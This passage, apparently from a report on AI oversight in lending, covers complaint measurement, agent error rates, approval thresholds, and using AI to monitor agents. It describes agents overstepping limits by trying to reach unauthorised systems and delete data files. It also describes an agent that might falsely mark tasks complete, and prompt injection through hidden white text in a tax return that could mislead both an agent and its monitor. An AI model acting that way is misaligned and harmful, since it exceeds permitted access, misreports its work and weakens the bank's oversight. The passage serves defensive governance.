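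However, the number of review requests is a poor measure of the model's error rate. Suppose the lender moves the review link to a page that few people find, and requests fall by three-quarters in both groups. The lender will now receive about 190 requests instead of 762, and nearly a quarter will still be justified. Managers won't be able to tell from either figure that the model is still wrongly refusing 900 people a month.

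People who complain also differ from those who don't. Hansson and Wozniak were well-known technologists with large audiences, while an applicant who works two jobs or struggles with the bank's language may give up. Borrowers whom the model wrongly approves have no reason to complain until they cannot repay. If managers corrected only the faults that customers complained about, they would mostly help confident applicants who had been refused.

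Complaints can also disappear before anyone counts them. In October 2024 the CFPB took action against Apple and Goldman over disputed Apple Card transactions, a separate matter from the credit limits. Apple had failed to pass on tens of thousands of disputes to Goldman, according to *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra*. The CFPB also found that Goldman had sent late, or never sent, about 145,000 letters resolving disputes. Four days before the card's launch, Goldman's board had heard that the disputes system was "not fully ready". Goldman neither admitted nor denied the findings. It agreed to pay a $45 million penalty and at least $19.8 million to customers, according to Fortune's *Apple and Goldman Sachs fined 89 million over Apple Card missteps* (2024).

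A bank that shares its customer service with a technology company should send test complaints through every channel and check that they arrive. It should also compare the number of complaints with the error rate in its random sample. If complaints halve while the error rate stays the same, customers are probably finding it harder to complain.

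## What changes when an AI agent acts instead of scoring?

When an AI agent acts, a bank has to supervise each step as well as the result, because a wrong step can do harm even if the result is right. The bank can review most steps afterwards. It needs a person's approval beforehand mainly for costly actions that it cannot undo, such as sending a large payment to a new account.

### From one score to twenty steps

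The loan model in the earlier examples returns one number, and ordinary software does the rest by fixed rules. Suppose the lender now gives 5,000 applications a month from self-employed people to an agent built on a large language model. The agent downloads an applicant's bank statements, emails her for a missing tax return, works out her income, runs the loan model, prepares the contract and pays out £8,000. It chooses these steps itself and may take different ones for the next applicant.

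Small error rates add up over many steps. If each of 20 steps is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the share of tasks with at least one error is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

That is about 910 of the 5,000 applications. To cut that share to 1%, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.95% of the time. According to The Asian Banker, the Financial Stability Board warns in its June draft that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake at any of them. With 200 steps at the original accuracy, 87% of tasks would contain an error.

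Errors are often not independent. An illegible tax return may cause several mistakes in the same task, so a given number of errors affects fewer tasks. With 20 steps and a 1% error rate at each, the share of tasks with an error could be as low as 1%, if the errors all fall in the same tasks, or as high as 20%, if no task has more than one. Some errors are also harmless, and the agent may correct others itself.

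Many financial firms are already trying agents. TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) cites a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey in which 52% of financial-sector respondents reported adopting them, including 29% still running pilots. The Asian Banker reported that JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, spoke of plans to deploy agents in 2026 that can run alone for hours, but said that longer-running agents were not yet secure enough for corporate use.

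### How a correct result can hide a wrong step

Suppose the agent approves the right loan and pays it into the right account, but along the way it emails the applicant's bank statements to another customer with the same name. A reviewer who checks only the final decision will find nothing wrong. Other mistakes are hard to see because the agent's later steps rely on them. If it takes the applicant's income from the wrong year's tax return, the affordability check and the contract will both use that figure, so the file will look consistent to the reviewer.

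An agent can also do things that nobody asked for. DIGIT describes a case study from the Board's final report in which a large life insurer found during testing that agents could be manipulated into trying to access unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. The case shows that such failures are possible, but it doesn't show how common they are.

Someone can manipulate an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, which is called prompt injection. An applicant could add a line of white text to her tax return telling the agent to treat her income as verified. She could also misstate her income on an application that a scoring model evaluates, but she could not give that model new instructions.

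For AI agents, the Financial Stability Board's June draft suggests regularly assessing specific actions and their consequences as well as output. It also suggests recording an agent's reasoning at each decision point, the data and tools it used, and the final outcome. Staff can then notice, for example, that an agent has opened far more customer files than its task required. The bank should trust the log of files opened and messages sent more than the agent's stated reasoning, since a language model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer. The bank's own systems should write that log so that the agent cannot alter it.

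With such a record, reviewers can sample whole tasks. If checking all 20 steps takes 40 minutes, one reviewer can check about 200 tasks a month and, at the 18% rate, should find errors in about 36.

### Which actions need approval beforehand?

Reviewing a sample afterwards protects customers only if the bank can still put the error right. Let q be the probability that an action is wrong, h the chance that a reviewer notices, L the loss if nobody corrects it, and r the share of that loss the bank can still avoid or recover afterwards. Review beforehand saves q·h·L on average, and review afterwards saves q·h·r·L. If the wait for approval costs d, approval beforehand is better when

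q · h · (1 − r) · L > d

The reviewer spends the same time in both cases, so her time drops out of the formula. The formula also ignores correct actions that she wrongly blocks, which would count against approval. If the bank can fully reverse an action, r is 1, the left-hand side is zero, and later review is always the better choice.

An instant bank transfer is hard to reverse, because once the money has gone, the bank can usually only ask the receiving bank to return it. Suppose an agent makes £8,000 payments using account details from emails, and sends one in 200 to the wrong account. If a reviewer would notice 80% of these errors, and the bank would recover a quarter of the money when an error is noticed after payment, then approval beforehand saves an average of £24 more per payment than review afterwards. That is probably worth an hour's delay.

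For a £40 refund, the same calculation gives 12p. The refund is just as hard to reverse, but the amount is too small to justify the wait. This supports the June draft's suggestion that firms require human approval, or authorisation by two people, for transactions above a certain value.

The lender should limit the total that the agent can pay per day and per customer, as well as the size of each payment. With only a per-payment limit, an agent that misreads the refund policy could send 10,000 refunds of £40 and lose £400,000 without reaching the limit. It could also split one large payment into several small ones.

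Ordinary software can replace some approvals. The bank could allow the agent only to request a payment, while a fixed program sends the exact amount in the signed contract to an account the bank has already verified. If that reduces wrong payments from one in 200 to one in 10,000, approval by a person saves only 48p more than later review. This is why the lender does not need a person to release every £8,000 loan that its scoring model approves. The June draft also suggests restricting agents' direct access to payment systems, but would have a person carry out the payment. That is sensible for large or unusual payments but probably excessive for routine ones.

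A bank can also make more actions reversible. It might hold new payments for an hour or keep deleted files for a month, which gives staff time to intervene without approving every action.

| Agent's action | Can the bank undo it? | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Correct an income figure | Yes, if it keeps the old one | Sample afterwards |
| Ask the applicant for a payslip | No, but a mistake does little harm | Standard wording, sample afterwards |
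| Refuse a loan | Mostly, within a day or two | Prompt sample, and human review on request |
| Pay a verified account under a signed contract | Rarely | Fixed software checks, with approval for the largest amounts |
| Pay a large sum to a new account | Rarely | Approval beforehand |
| Send a customer's documents to a new outside recipient | No | Approval beforehand |
| Permanently delete records | No | Block the agent from doing it |

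The law may require human involvement even where this test does not. From July 2027, for instance, the EU will require meaningful human intervention when an agent closes customers' accounts after money-laundering checks.

Requiring approval at only a few points saves a great deal of labour. At three minutes per approval, one approval per task would need fewer than two reviewers, while approving all 20 steps would need about 36 people. Reviewers could still become careless, so the June draft's check for rubber-stamping applies to them too. The draft also recommends investigating constant overrides, because the agent may be pursuing the wrong aims. The approval screen should show evidence from outside the agent, such as the registered name on the receiving account, because an agent that has misunderstood a document will repeat the mistake in its summary.

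Agents also make a stop switch harder to use. Turning off a scoring model leaves the lender with unscored applications, but turning off an agent may leave some applicants with signed contracts and no money. Staff can safely finish the interrupted work only if they can see which steps the agent had completed, which is another reason to keep the record.

### The Financial Stability Board's final guidance

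The Board's final report of October 2026 supports approval at selected points, with risk-based triggers that determine when an agent must ask for it, and closer oversight of higher-risk uses. CNA reports that the Board strengthened its recommendations on agents because of feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in the technology, and the distinct risks and controls involved.

For the hypothetical lender, such triggers could include a payment above £5,000 to a new account or any action outside the agent's original task. The lender should enforce them in software that the agent cannot change. Instructing the agent to ask before making large payments is weaker, because an agent that misinterprets its task may misinterpret that instruction too.

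The Board also dropped the draft's advice to adapt human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". According to CNA, the final text instead has firms recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This is an improvement. An employee told to clear a backlog of document requests by Friday knows not to just mark them all as complete, but an agent might do so because nobody had ruled it out. The threat of dismissal also gives an agent no reason to be careful.

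Some staff controls are still useful for agents, whether or not the bank thinks of them as employees. The June draft recommends giving each agent only the access it needs for its task and its own identifier, which lets the bank trace an action to the agent that took it.

An agent may also change more easily than a scoring model. According to PYMNTS, the final report warns that new prompts or tools can alter what an agent does and what it can do. The hypothetical lender's loan model stays the same until developers release a new version, but a manager could give an agent access to the payment system in a few minutes. The lender should treat that access as a material change and retest the agent before granting it.

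### What applies in the United States?

The US guidance on model risk of April 2026 excludes generative AI and agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies say that banks should use their own risk management and governance to choose controls for any tools the guidance does not cover. Banks can therefore experiment, but the guidance does not specify which of an agent's actions need approval or how to test the agent.

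Despite the exclusion, the guidance still covers a boosted-tree model that an agent runs to decide on a loan. It also treats poor inputs as a source of model risk, so a bank should be concerned if an agent keeps supplying the model with the wrong income. But an agent that sends documents to the wrong person may cause no error in any model that the guidance covers.

The laws on credit refusals and discrimination apply whichever technology a bank uses, and supervisors can still act against unsafe or unsound practices.

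The agencies planned to follow the guidance with a request for information on AI, which would ask banks and others for evidence and views but would not itself create any duties. Banks should therefore set their own limits for agents instead of waiting for the request to lead to new guidance.

### Can AI monitor AI?

The main argument for using AI to monitor agents is volume. At three minutes a step, one person would need almost three years of full-time work to check the 100,000 steps the lender's agent takes each month. The Asian Banker reports that the June draft says AI monitoring is expected to become warranted as the number of agents grows. The software would alert staff when an agent's performance or behaviour goes outside set limits.

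Suppose the agent gets 1,000 of its 100,000 steps wrong, and a monitor flags 90% of the wrong steps and 1% of the right ones. Staff receive 900 justified alerts and 990 false ones. At three minutes each, one person could investigate them all in under 100 hours. Even though more than half the alerts are false, the monitor reduces the number of steps to investigate from 100,000 to 1,890.

This result depends on the monitor catching 90% of the agent's wrong steps. If the monitor uses the same language model as the agent, it may misread the same tax returns, and hidden instructions that mislead the agent may mislead the monitor too. If it makes the same mistake as the agent in 300 of the 1,000 wrong steps and flags 90% of the rest, it catches only 630. Managers who see fewer justified alerts could then wrongly conclude that the agent has improved.

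The US guidance addresses a similar danger in ordinary models by advising banks to consider the combined risk from models that rely on the same assumptions, data or methods, since one fault could affect them all. The lender can reduce this risk for an agent and its monitor by having them use different methods and sources, as the Financial Stability Board's draft advises for comparing AI systems in general. For example, the monitor could compare the income the agent recorded with the deposits in the applicant's account instead of rereading her tax return. For simple limits, such as the maximum payment, a fixed rule is better than a second AI system because it gives the same answer every time.

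The lender can measure what the monitor misses the same way it tests its reviewers, by planting errors and checking a random sample of the steps the monitor did not flag.

The best-documented bank deployment in the Board's draft is the fraud agent described earlier, which the bank built in three months. According to The Asian Banker, the agent has helped to write or update three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, but fraud analysts approve every new rule. The results therefore support using an agent with human approval at a well-chosen point, but they do not test AI monitoring. Each approval governs thousands of later payments, so the bank has time to check each rule carefully.

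The bank is accountable for the monitor, as it is for the agent, even when it buys the monitor from a vendor. It should name a manager for each and give control of the monitor's alert thresholds to someone who does not run the agent. Otherwise, a head of lending with too few staff to investigate alerts could raise the thresholds, much as U.S. Bank limited its money-laundering alerts to the number its investigators could handle. A second monitor to watch the first would not solve this problem, because someone would still have to decide what counts as an alert and make sure staff respond.
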